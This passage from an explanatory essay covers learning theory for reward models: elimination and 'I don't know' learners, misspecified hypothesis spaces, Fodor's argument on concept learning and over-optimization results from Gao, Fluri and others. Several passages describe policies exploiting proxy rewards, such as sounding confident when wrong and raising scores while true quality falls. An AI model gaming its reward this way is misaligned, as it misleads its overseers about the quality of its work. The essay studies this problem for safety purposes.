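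The circle example requires fewer labels on average than in the worst case. Most lines cut off a sizeable arc, and Dasgupta shows that if every rule is equally likely to be correct, the expected number of labels grows only with log m. He also analyses a greedy strategy, in which the learner always asks the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly. Under the same assumption, this strategy needs on average at most 4 ln|H| times as many labels as the best possible one. That factor is about 55 for 2²⁰ hypotheses, so the guarantee is loose. For some hypothesis spaces, even the best strategy needs a large share of the labels. If each rule approves a fixed number d of the m cases, with d at least 2 and at most half of m, every strategy needs at least m/8 labels on average.

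A learner could also give the hypotheses unequal weights. It seems reasonable to treat h as far more probable than "h, except on case 48,213", and to stop asking for labels once the hypotheses holding most of the remaining weight agree. Dasgupta accepts this only if the weights reflect how likely each rule really is. The case for h then rests partly on the learner's prior assumptions, because the labels fit the rules with exceptions equally well.

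The exceptions are nearly harmless for an overseer who wants to be right on most cases. Angluin shows that the number of random labels needed to approximately learn her one-string rules grows only in proportion to n, since a wrong guess about a rare string adds almost nothing to the error rate. Online learning is easier still. Littlestone observes that the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake on these rules, because it predicts "bad" until it receives the one string that the correct rule approves. But that mistake is on the exception itself, so an overseer worried about one rare and disastrous answer would have to rule out the exceptions before the model encounters them.

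### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that, for each case, either predict the label or answer "I don't know". The learner receives the true label only when it answers "I don't know". A single wrong prediction counts as failure, and the probability of failure must stay below δ. The number of "I don't know" answers is also limited, because otherwise a learner could succeed by never predicting.

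Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a traveller who repeats the same journey and wants the cheapest route. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. The traveller tries the middle route, which costs 13, and fits a set of weights to the costs observed there. These weights fit the data perfectly and predict that the top route would cost 14, so the traveller never tries it, although it actually costs 12. The prediction was wrong because the costs on the middle route could not show the separate effect of one of the features. Their proposed learner would recognise that the data do not determine the cost of the top route, and would try that route to find out.

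A reward model has a similar problem if its training data contains only correct, confident, long answers and wrong, hesitant, short ones. Any weights that score the first kind high and the second kind low will fit the labels, so the labels don't determine the score of a correct, hesitant, short answer. The model will still score such an answer, and nothing in the score will show that the data left it undetermined.

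When H is finite and the labels contain no noise, the learner can use elimination to tell which cases it can predict. If all the surviving hypotheses agree on a case, the learner predicts what they predict. If any two disagree, it returns "I don't know" and then uses the label to eliminate at least one of them. The learner therefore declines at most |H| − 1 times, or at most twice with the three single-feature rules. A learner can also memorize the label of each case it meets, and decline at most once per case.

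Whether memorization or elimination is better depends on the problem. In one of the paper's examples, a bar has n regular customers. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there without another, the peacemaker. The learner has to predict whether a given group will fight. With 20 customers, there are over a million possible groups to memorize but only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so elimination is better. Memorization is better in the three-feature example with all 256 concepts, because it needs only eight labels, while elimination can need up to 255.

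A learner that must never be wrong may have to decline to predict very often. Suppose a rule approves an answer only if it has every feature on an unknown list, chosen from n features. An online learner that predicts "bad" whenever it is unsure will make at most n + 1 mistakes. A learner that may not guess could have to decline and request the label a number of times that grows as 2^(n/2). With 40 features, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second could request on the order of a million labels.

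The next table compares the guarantees for two hypothesis spaces of 2²⁰ rules each. In the first, each rule is a cut-off on a scale with 2²⁰ steps. In the second, each rule approves exactly one of 2²⁰ cases.

| What is counted | Cut-off rules | One-case rules |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels sufficient for 1% error with 99% confidence | about 1,850 | about 1,850 |
| Mistakes by the halving algorithm | at most 20 | at most 1 |
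| Chosen questions needed to identify the rule | 20 | up to 1,048,575 |
| "I don't know" responses | up to 1,048,575 | up to 1,048,575 |

The cut-off rules are easy to learn if the learner chooses its questions, but hard if it has to wait for cases and isn't allowed to guess. An adversary can then present cases from the top of the scale down, one step at a time, so that each label rules out only one cut-off.

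Making all these requests gives the learner a guarantee that holds whatever cases it meets. Li and colleagues designed the framework for settings where the learner's own behaviour affects which cases come next, such as training a policy on a reward model. A reward model that could output "I don't know" would flag an unfamiliar answer for a person to judge instead of giving it a score that the policy might learn to exploit.

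### The conditions behind the guarantees

All of these results require H to contain the intended concept. The proof for the halving algorithm, for example, relies on one hypothesis being consistent with every label. If no hypothesis in H is right, the labels may eventually rule out all of them, which would reveal the problem. But before that happens, the remaining hypotheses may all misclassify the same example, and a learner that relies on their agreement will be confidently wrong. Li and colleagues list learning a target outside H as an open problem.

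The labels also have to be right, because the learner never restores a rule it has eliminated. With the three single-feature rules, if a rater carelessly rejects one correct, hesitant, short answer, the learner eliminates the "correct" rule and keeps "confident" and "long". The learner can guard against random slips by collecting many labels before eliminating anything. By a formula in Li and colleagues' paper, estimating the share of raters who would approve a single answer to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence, takes about 26,500 independent labels. Extra labels do not correct errors that the raters share.

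Finally, either future cases must resemble past ones or the learner must be able to get more labels. The random-example guarantee relies on the first condition. An online learner sees the right answer after each prediction, and the other learners can ask for it. A reward model trained once on a fixed set of labels usually meets neither condition once the policy changes, unless developers keep collecting labels on the policy's new answers.

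## When no available hypothesis matches the intended concept

The guarantees for learning by elimination assume that H contains the intended concept. Suppose an overseer wants a reward model to prefer the correct answer in each pair, but H contains only the rules "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the more confident answer". The longer answer is correct in 70% of pairs and the more confident one in 60%. The raters always choose the correct answer.

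A learner that deletes every rule that a label contradicts soon has none left. The probability of surviving ten labels is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, for the length rule and 0.6¹⁰, or under 1%, for the confidence rule. The overseer can infer from the empty version space that a rule is missing, but not which one.

### How a learner becomes certain of a wrong rule

Real raters slip, so practical learners allow for noise, and the warning disappears. Consider a Bayesian learner that gives each rule a starting probability of 50% and assumes that labels agree with the right rule 80% of the time. A label that agrees with a rule multiplies its weight by 0.8, and a label that disagrees multiplies it by 0.2. Each extra match for one rule over the other therefore multiplies the odds by four. If the matches arrive at their average rates, the learner's beliefs develop as follows:

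| Labels | Matches for length | Matches for confidence | Odds in favour of length | Probability of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 12 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 50 | 35 | 30 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 70 | 60 | about a million to 1 | 99.9999% |

Held-out accuracy stays at 70% throughout. The probabilities only compare the two rules. A rule that preferred correct answers would have matched all 100 labels and been favored over the length rule by about 10¹⁸ to 1, but it is outside H, so its probability starts at zero and no evidence can raise it.

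Two rules that match the labels equally well still lead to false certainty. If length and confidence each matched 70% of labels, independently of one another, chance alone would put one of them ahead by about 16 matches on average after 1,000 labels. A lead of four gives odds of 256 to 1 in favor of the leading rule, so the learner would usually be almost certain of whichever rule happened to be ahead.

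Learning theory still offers a guarantee when H lacks the intended concept, but a weaker one. If a learner returns whichever rule makes the fewest errors on

m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²)

random labels, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate is within 2ε of the best rule in H. For 2²⁰ hypotheses and ε = δ = 0.01, this takes about 96,000 labels, compared with 1,850 when some rule in H is exactly right. If the best rule is wrong 30% of the time, the guarantee allows the learner to be wrong 32% of the time.

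The overseer can also check how well the winning rule fits in absolute terms. In the example, the expected match rate was 80% and the actual rate was 70%. With 1,000 labels, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than once in a billion trials. But if the learner also infers the noise rate from the data, it will estimate that raters err 30% of the time, and the fit will no longer distinguish a missing concept from careless raters. The 70% to 80% accuracy typical of reward models is compatible with either explanation.

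### Robots that notice when nothing fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, used the noise estimate itself as a warning. A person guided a robot arm as it carried a cup, and the robot inferred what the person cared about from the path. H contained 19 ways of weighting three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. If a weighting θ gives path x the cost C(x), the robot assumed that the probability of the person choosing x was proportional to

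e^(−βC(x)).

The number β measures how reliably people choose low-cost paths. At β = 0 they move at random, and at high β they nearly always take the lowest-cost path. Many earlier methods fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimated it together with θ. If every weighting fits the person's behaviour only at a low β, H probably lacks whatever the person cares about.

Twelve people gave demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced a high β for the correct weighting. When they kept it away from their own bodies, H had no feature for this, and the robot's belief was almost uniform over all the weightings, at the lowest values of β.

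The warning sometimes failed when the researchers changed the starting position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now also stayed well away from the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took a short path that ignored the laptop, and these demonstrations gave a low β. All 12 demonstrations together lowered the robot's confidence, though the laptop weighting remained slightly more probable. Distance from the laptop happened to correlate with distance from the body, so the robot could detect the mistake only from paths that kept away from one but not the other.

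Bobu and colleagues also tested physical corrections, in which people pushed the robot's arm while it moved. The robot compared each push with the smallest one that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Pushing straight down lowers a cup efficiently. Turning a cup upright may also lower it, but inefficiently, so β is low. A robot that learned fully from every push interpreted these turns as corrections to height, and its path began to oscillate. In a study with 12 participants, a robot that learned less from low-β pushes ended up significantly closer to the intended behaviour when H lacked the relevant feature, and did no worse when H contained it.

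The method is harder to apply to a large H, because some wrong hypothesis will often explain a given demonstration well. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem that only more, and more varied, data can reduce. A low β also doesn't show whether the fault lies in H or in the assumption about how people make mistakes. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), Bobu and other colleagues went from detecting the problem to fixing it. When the robot could not explain a correction, it asked the person to guide it from places where the missing feature was strong to places where it was weak, and a neural network learned the feature from these movements.

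### Wrong assumptions about the options people had

Even if H contains the right rule, the learner can infer the wrong one if it is mistaken about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

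The robot assumes that a person with options C chooses c with probability

P(c) = e^(βr(c)) / Σ e^(βr(c′)),

where r is the reward and the sum covers every option c′ in C. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the options appear in the denominator, a wrong list changes what the same choice implies about r. If the person chooses something the robot thought impossible, the robot can recognize its mistake and fall back on safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied the cases that give no such warning.

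Simulated people demonstrated routes across four 20 × 20 grids containing lava. Each person chose the best route from one list, but the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from a different list. Regret measures how much worse the robot then performed than it would have with the correct list, so a negative value means the mistake helped. Each row of the table covers 24 trials.

| Robot's list compared with the person's | Could the person choose the best route on either list? | Mean regret |
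|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong list often did no harm. A few cases of very high regret raised the mean in the last row, where the maximum was 24.7. In one example, the person had only bad routes available and chose the one with slightly less lava. On the robot's list, that route was the longest and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long journeys, when the person actually disliked both. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes this kind of error less likely.

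A developer who collects comparisons at least knows which two answers the rater was shown. But a rater who reads only the opening of each answer is in the same position as the shopper, and the formula still treats the choice as a judgement of the full texts. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows more generally that small, specially constructed biases in human behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also identifies conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the human.

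### What a neural network can express and what training reaches

Unlike a robot with three features, a reward model with billions of adjustable weights doesn't have an obviously limited H. Mathematicians proved in the late 1980s that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang et al., 2017) showed that image classifiers can be trained to fit random labels. Some setting of such a network's weights will fit almost any set of labels, so the version space almost never becomes empty.

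The intended concept may well be among these settings, but training explores very few of them, because it starts from one setting and makes many small changes that reduce the loss. For example, a small network can compute a rule that approves an input if an odd number of 30 switches are on. Yet a version that ignores just one switch agrees with the rule on exactly half of all inputs, which is no better than guessing. A nearly correct network can therefore have no lower loss than one that guesses, so the loss gives training almost no indication of which small changes lead toward the rule. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah analysed this kind of failure in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017).

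The hypothesis space that training will reach is thus much smaller than the one the network can express. A developer can change the smaller space without changing the architecture, by using different starting weights, more varied labels or longer training. The starting weights also depend on pretraining, which makes some concepts easier to learn than others. For most concepts, the practical worry is therefore inductive bias, because training may reach a proxy first and stay there if the proxy already fits the labels.

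Other gaps remain no matter how long the model is trained. If a reward model reads only an AI agent's closing summary, it must give the same score to any two courses of action that produce the same summary. Giving each answer a single score also restricts H. Raters who judge each pair on a different quality might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but no three numbers can reproduce that cycle. If each preference is equally common in the data, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so a model of any size would predict a 50% chance for each pair. A generative reward model that reads both answers together could represent the cycle.

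### Fodor's argument that learning cannot add concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that learning never lets anyone express a concept they could not express before. His argument runs as follows:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against experience.
2. A learner can test only hypotheses that it can represent.
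3. To learn a concept C, the learner must confirm a hypothesis of the form "something is C if and only if it is F", where F expresses the same concept as C.
4. The learner could therefore already express C, by means of F, before learning it.
5. So learning cannot increase what the learner is able to express.

Fodor at first accepted that people could learn complex concepts by combining simpler ones, such as "green" and "triangular". But he thought that few everyday concepts can be defined in simpler terms, so he concluded that most of them must be innate and that experience triggers them rather than teaching them. In *LOT 2* (2008) he denied that people could learn even complex concepts by combining simpler ones, because a learner must already represent "green or triangular" to test it as a hypothesis.

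This argument applies fully to learning by elimination, which can never return a rule outside H. Some researchers accept that limit but deny that it matters much. They point out that a few basic concepts and ways of combining them generate infinitely many others, most of which the learner has never considered. *Bootstrapping in a Language of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) describes a program that starts with simple operations on sets and the ability to define a rule in terms of itself. It combines these into a general rule for counting, using number words paired with sets of objects as data. The program could express this rule from the start, but it still had to find it, just as training has to find one of the many functions a network can compute. This reply works best for concepts that have definitions, so it leaves much of Fodor's original case unanswered.

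In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Carey rejects the first premise. Young children memorize "one, two, three, four…" before they know what most of the words mean. They gradually connect the first few words to small groups of objects, then notice that the next word goes with one more object. By extending this pattern, they acquire exact concepts such as "seven", which Carey argues they could not previously express. A defender of Fodor can answer that children who notice the pattern must already be able to represent it. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield object in *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap* (2006) that the evidence also fits a number system that eventually returns to its starting point. This is close to the problem of plus and quus, and Carey's account still needs to explain why children prefer the ordinary numbers.

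In *Radical Concept Nativism* (2002), Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis challenge the third premise. They argue that a learner can acquire a concept without confirming an equivalent description. A child who sees a porcupine may store its appearance, assume that some hidden nature makes it the kind of animal it is, and form a new mental symbol for animals of that kind. The stored appearance does not define the concept, because the child can accept that a porcupine without spines is still a porcupine. The concept of a porcupine therefore need not be innate, even if the general way of learning about animals is.

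Network training resembles this account more than Fodor's first premise, since a network can develop a new internal feature without first representing a rule for it. The child's assumption about hidden natures links the new symbol to porcupines rather than to spiny-looking things. Without something equally effective, a reward model's new feature could track answers that raters approve rather than correct answers.

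### Feedback on how to interpret feedback

An overseer who discovers that H or the assumptions about noise are wrong cannot say so with another binary label. In *Learning Normativity*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski describes a learner that would accept such corrections. He models it on language learning. Native speakers recognize most correct usage, but they cannot state all the rules and they make mistakes. A child can learn from examples, corrections and rules without treating any of them as infallible. Demski likewise argues that approval should count as evidence of correct behaviour but not as its definition.

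If an overseer learns that raters never looked up the citations they approved, Demski's learner could accept this as a correction and reinterpret every earlier approval as evidence about how the citation looked rather than whether it was real. A standard reward model has no mechanism for this, so developers would have to change the data or the loss and retrain it.

The follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, also proposes feedback on the learner's reasoning, including which kinds of hypothesis it should consider. Simply deleting bad hypotheses achieves little because the learner does not generalize from the deletion. Suppose it gives "more words" a probability of 40%, "more characters" 40% and "correct" 20%. If the overseer deletes "more words", the remaining probabilities rise in proportion, so "more characters", a nearly identical rule, rises to 67%, while the intended concept,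 "correct", rises only to 33%.

A second set of hypotheses could predict which of the first set the overseer would reject, but those hypotheses might be faulty too. Demski therefore wants feedback to reach the whole process, including the part that interprets feedback. This makes the learner's beliefs circular, because its trust in a hypothesis may depend on that hypothesis's own standard for judging hypotheses, and each new observation changes both. Demski writes, "How all of this should work seems quite unclear." He suspects that several of his requirements have easy solutions individually, but that these solutions might not work together.

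People can also give explicit feedback on only a limited number of levels of learning about learning, so lessons from one level have to carry over to the others. Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, questions whether language has the single standard of correctness that Demski's example suggests, since journalism and fiction follow different norms. The reviewers also point out that a learner that judges its own methods would depend heavily on its initial prior, and that such learners might reach different conclusions. The learner must interpret corrections to its methods using the methods it already has. If it starts with a strong enough tendency to reward length, it might take "reward correctness, not length" as a request for longer explanations of why an answer is correct.

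## Why high accuracy does not show which concept was learned

High held-out accuracy shows that a reward model has learned something general, because a model that had merely memorized its training labels would do no better than chance on new pairs. It does not follow that the model learned the intended concept. The argument against that inference runs as follows:

1. Held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases.
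2. A proxy can agree with the intended concept on nearly all cases from that source.
3. Held-out accuracy therefore barely separates a model that learned the proxy from one that learned the concept.
4. A policy trained to raise the score will produce cases where the two differ.
5. So a reward model with high held-out accuracy may give wrong scores on the cases that shape the policy.

The premise that training and test pairs come from the same source is true by definition, but only for held-out accuracy. A benchmark such as RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers, uses a different source and can expose proxies its designers anticipated. Whether a close proxy exists depends on the data. Varied prompts weaken many accidental correlations, and no theorem guarantees that a plausible proxy will hold in 95% of pairs. The other two premises need some arithmetic and evidence about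 how policies behave.

### What a close proxy does to the score

Suppose the more confident answer is also the correct one in 95% of pairs, and 20% of the labels are random errors. The rule "prefer the correct answer" then matches 80% of labels. The rule "prefer the confident answer" matches 80% of labels where confidence and correctness agree. Where they conflict, it matches only the labels that are mistakes, which are 20% of them. Its accuracy is

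0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77%.

A tester who measures 77% accuracy can't interpret the result without knowing the ceiling, the best accuracy any model could reach. If raters mislabel 20% of pairs, the ceiling is 80% and the model is three points below it, but if they mislabel 23%, the model has reached the ceiling. Measuring how often raters agree only narrows the ceiling to a range, which was about 12 points wide for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

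When labels are noisy, even a model that has learned the right ranking can have low measured accuracy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of human raters and drew noisy labels from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% contradicted the large model's own ranking. A smaller model that copied this ranking perfectly would match only 66.4% of the labels, and a tester who didn't know how the labels were generated might reject it.

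Even knowing the exact accuracy ceiling would not show which rule the model learned. By the same calculation, a model that follows correctness but errs at random on 5% of pairs also scores 77%. It makes as many mistakes as the other model, which errs whenever a wrong answer sounds confident.

The held-out data contain evidence that would distinguish the models. In about 50 of 1,000 pairs, one answer is confident but wrong and the other is hesitant but correct. On those 50 pairs, the "correct" rule would match about 40 labels and the "confident" rule about 10, which is far too large a gap to be chance. Averaged over all 1,000 pairs, the gap shrinks to three percentage points. To find the 50 pairs, the tester has to suspect that a model is rewarding confidence and know which answers are correct.

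The gap grows when confidence and correctness come apart:

| Pairs in which the confident answer is correct | Accuracy of "correct" | Accuracy of "confident" |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 77% |
| 75% | 80% | 65% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 25% | 80% | 35% |

Training a policy on the "confident" rule tends to shift the data toward the lower rows of this table. It is usually easier to sound sure than to be right, so the policy can raise its score by writing every answer in a confident tone, including the wrong ones. Confidence is then a weak sign of correctness in the policy's new answers.

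### Ambiguity that changes nothing

Labels never fully determine a reward model's scores, but some of what they leave undetermined doesn't matter. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so a developer could add 3 to every score for one prompt and subtract 10 from every score for another without changing the loss. The ranking of answers to each prompt would stay the same, and so would the best policy, because a chatbot chooses its answer but not its prompt. These constants would matter only if someone compared scores across prompts, for example to decide which conversations a person should review.

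*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when ambiguity about the reward function matters. The test covers every reward function that would still fit an unlimited amount of data of a given kind. If they all give the same result for some purpose, the remaining ambiguity is harmless for that purpose. The paper studies an agent that moves through a series of states and earns a reward at each step, while a person compares stretches of its behaviour by total reward.

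If the person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, comparisons of every possible stretch of a run determine the reward for every step that can occur. Comparisons of only complete runs from a starting state do not, because moving reward from the steps that lead into a state to the steps that lead out of it leaves the differences between the runs' totals unchanged. This shift doesn't affect which policy is best.

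Error-free comparisons can reveal less than noisy ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the rate at which someone picks the worse option shows how close the two options are in value. Someone who never picks the worse option reveals only the order. For example, three outcomes worth 0, 5 and 8 have the same order as three worth 0, 5 and 20. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain 5 and an even chance of the best or worst outcome. The agent should take the certain 5 under the first set of values, where the gamble is worth 4 on average, but should gamble under the second, where it is worth 10. Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity in most kinds of data is harmless for computing the best policy in a fixed environment, but that error-free comparisons are an exception.

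The reassuring part of this result relies on unlimited data about everything that can happen. Comparisons don't constrain the reward for steps that never occur. According to the paper, if the agent later enters an environment where it can reach very different states, its learned reward there will depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is an answer that the original policy almost never produced.

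Smaller changes can cause errors when the reward is learned from demonstrations of good behaviour. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 10 and −8, so an expert would make the same choices under both. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely, the first average stays at 1 and the second rises to 8.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for such data, the learned reward can take any value wherever the odds have changed. The proof requires rewards that may depend on the outcome as well as the action, and it does not carry over directly to Bradley–Terry comparisons.

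### Why obvious cases teach so little

Clear-cut labels contain few errors, but collecting only those labels leaves out the information needed to determine the trade-offs. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove this for an observer who watches someone make yes-or-no decisions and tries to infer how they weigh two kinds of mistake.

One example is deciding whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. Let q be the probability that the traveller is infected, c the loss from quarantining a healthy person, and 1 − c the loss from releasing an infected one. The expected loss is c(1 − q) for quarantine and (1 − c)q for release, so the best decision is to quarantine whenever q is at least c. The value of c is low for someone who cares most about public health and high for someone who cares most about freedom of movement.

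If every traveller has had a perfect test, q is always 0 or 1, so everyone quarantines the infected and releases the healthy, whatever their value of c. Laidlaw and Russell show that no method can reliably recover c in this case, however many decisions it is given. For any method, there is some value of c for which its estimate is far off at least half the time.

Uncertain cases make it possible to estimate the threshold c if enough of them fall near it. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula implies that estimating c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 370 decisions. If 99% of cases are obvious and the remaining 1% are spread evenly, it takes about 37,000.

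In the second situation, accuracy is almost useless for judging whether an observer has understood a person's preferences. An observer who believed c was 0.2 when it was 0.8 would mispredict only the cases with q between those values, or 0.6% of the total. The observer's predictions would be 99.4% accurate despite a belief about the person's priorities that was nearly the opposite of the truth.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the probabilities the person was working with, which is rarely true for human raters, but its lesson still applies to reward models that weigh several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. Developers who discard contested pairs to reduce noise may lose many of the pairs that show how the overseer trades one quality against another. However, some pairs are contested only because of careless labelling, so keeping all of them also keeps some noise.

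### Low average error and a bad policy

Undetermined scores become harmful when a policy optimizes for them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which a chatbot has three possible answers to a prompt. Each answer has a true chance of being acceptable and a learned score that gives 60% weight to that chance and 40% to an irrelevant feature.

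| Answer | How often the chatbot writes it | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score ranks both A and B incorrectly against C. But C is so rare that the score would still correctly rank about 92.5% of pairs of different answers drawn from the chatbot.

Developers usually train a policy to raise its score while paying a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The standard measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the policy favours answers it used to write rarely. If λ is the size of the penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A small λ therefore means hard optimization. Applying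 this formula to the three answers gives:

| Penalty λ | Share of answer C | Average score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | over 99% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The policy first replaces B with A, and quality improves. It then replaces A with C, and quality falls below where it started. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would not see that quality had fallen.

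*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) proves a general result of this kind, that a learned reward can have low expected error while the policy that maximizes it has high regret. Expected error is the average distance between the learned and true rewards on the training distribution, relative to the range of the true reward. Regret is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best possible, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, so it ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

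A simple case with one prompt and a finite list of answers, whose true rewards range from 0 to 1, shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a terrible answer with a true reward of 0 appears once in 1,000 training cases, and the learned reward is right about every other answer but gives this one a score of 1.01. The expected error is 0.00101, because the mistake affects only a thousandth of the cases. With error-free labels, the model would rank at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly. Yet a policy that maximizes the learned reward will always give the terrible answer, so its regret is 1.

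For an agent that takes many steps, the same construction raises the reward of every step that some bad policy would take. The error stays small if those steps are rare in the training data. The theorem proves that such a reward function exists and fits the data. It does not prove that training would find it, so how often real networks make such errors has to be measured.

If every answer has a probability of at least p in the training distribution, an expected error of ε limits both the error on any single answer and the regret of choosing the highest-scoring answer to ε/p. With 1,000 equally likely answers and an expected error of 0.0001, regret can't exceed 0.1. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that a low enough error guarantees low regret when the data cover every possible step. This guarantee doesn't help with language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about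 10⁹⁴⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens, and the rarest are so improbable that no achievable error is low enough to give a useful limit on regret.

Fluri and colleagues also show that a KL penalty helps less than one might expect. Suppose the terrible answer has an original probability of one in a million and λ is 0.1. By the formula for the best policy, a score of 2.6 is enough for the policy to give this answer at least 90% of the time, yet the mistake adds only 0.0000026 to the expected error. As an answer gets rarer, the penalty for giving it grows only logarithmically, while a mistake in its score adds proportionally less to the expected error, so large mistakes are easier to miss.

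A firm limit on how far the policy can move works better than a penalty, because a high enough score can outweigh a penalty. If the KL divergence may not exceed 2, the policy can give an answer that originally had a one-in-a-million chance at most about 18% of the time, whatever its score. Best-of-N sampling is safer still, because choosing the best of 16 answers can raise the chance of any particular answer by at most a factor of 16, from one in a million to one in 62,500. These limits also restrict how much the policy can gain from a good reward model.

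### Over-optimization in experiments

Over-optimization occurs when further training raises the score but lowers the quality the score was supposed to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it systematically at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, as the true standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and kept 10% of the pairs for validation. They trained smaller proxy models on the rest, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

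The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, it closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling, and
d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. In the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is half what it would have been if the initial rate had continued. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also fit samples of up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

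The fall in true reward bears on what the reward model learned. Suppose a proxy score is the true reward plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. Optimizing the score partly selects for lucky noise, so the true reward rises more slowly than the score (half as fast if the noise varies as much as the reward), but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to proxies that fail outside their training distribution, for instance by rewarding length past the point where it improves an answer. Of the two models that scored 77%, the one that makes random slips would mostly slow the policy's progress, whereas the one that learned a mistaken rule could reverse it.

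Gao and colleagues report what they call weak evidence that validation loss does predict how well a reward model will withstand optimization. Models with equal validation loss seemed about equally robust, whether they had reached that loss through more parameters or more data. If this holds, it applies at least to models with similar architectures trained on labels from the same source. Such models probably share many of their biases, so the finding gives less reason to trust validation loss when comparing models built in different ways. It also doesn't establish how low the loss must be for optimization to be safe.

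Aouad and colleagues returned to the subject in September 2026 with newer models and asked how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy may diverge by at most K and the reward model learns from M comparisons, the greatest possible gain is roughly

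σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula combines two limits. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. The best of m normal draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log m), which grows very slowly with m. Limiting the divergence to K limits the policy's gain to about that of choosing the best of e^K answers. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimization brings no gain and may do harm. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore justifies raising K by only about 2.3, which in best-of-N sampling means drawing about ten times as many samples.

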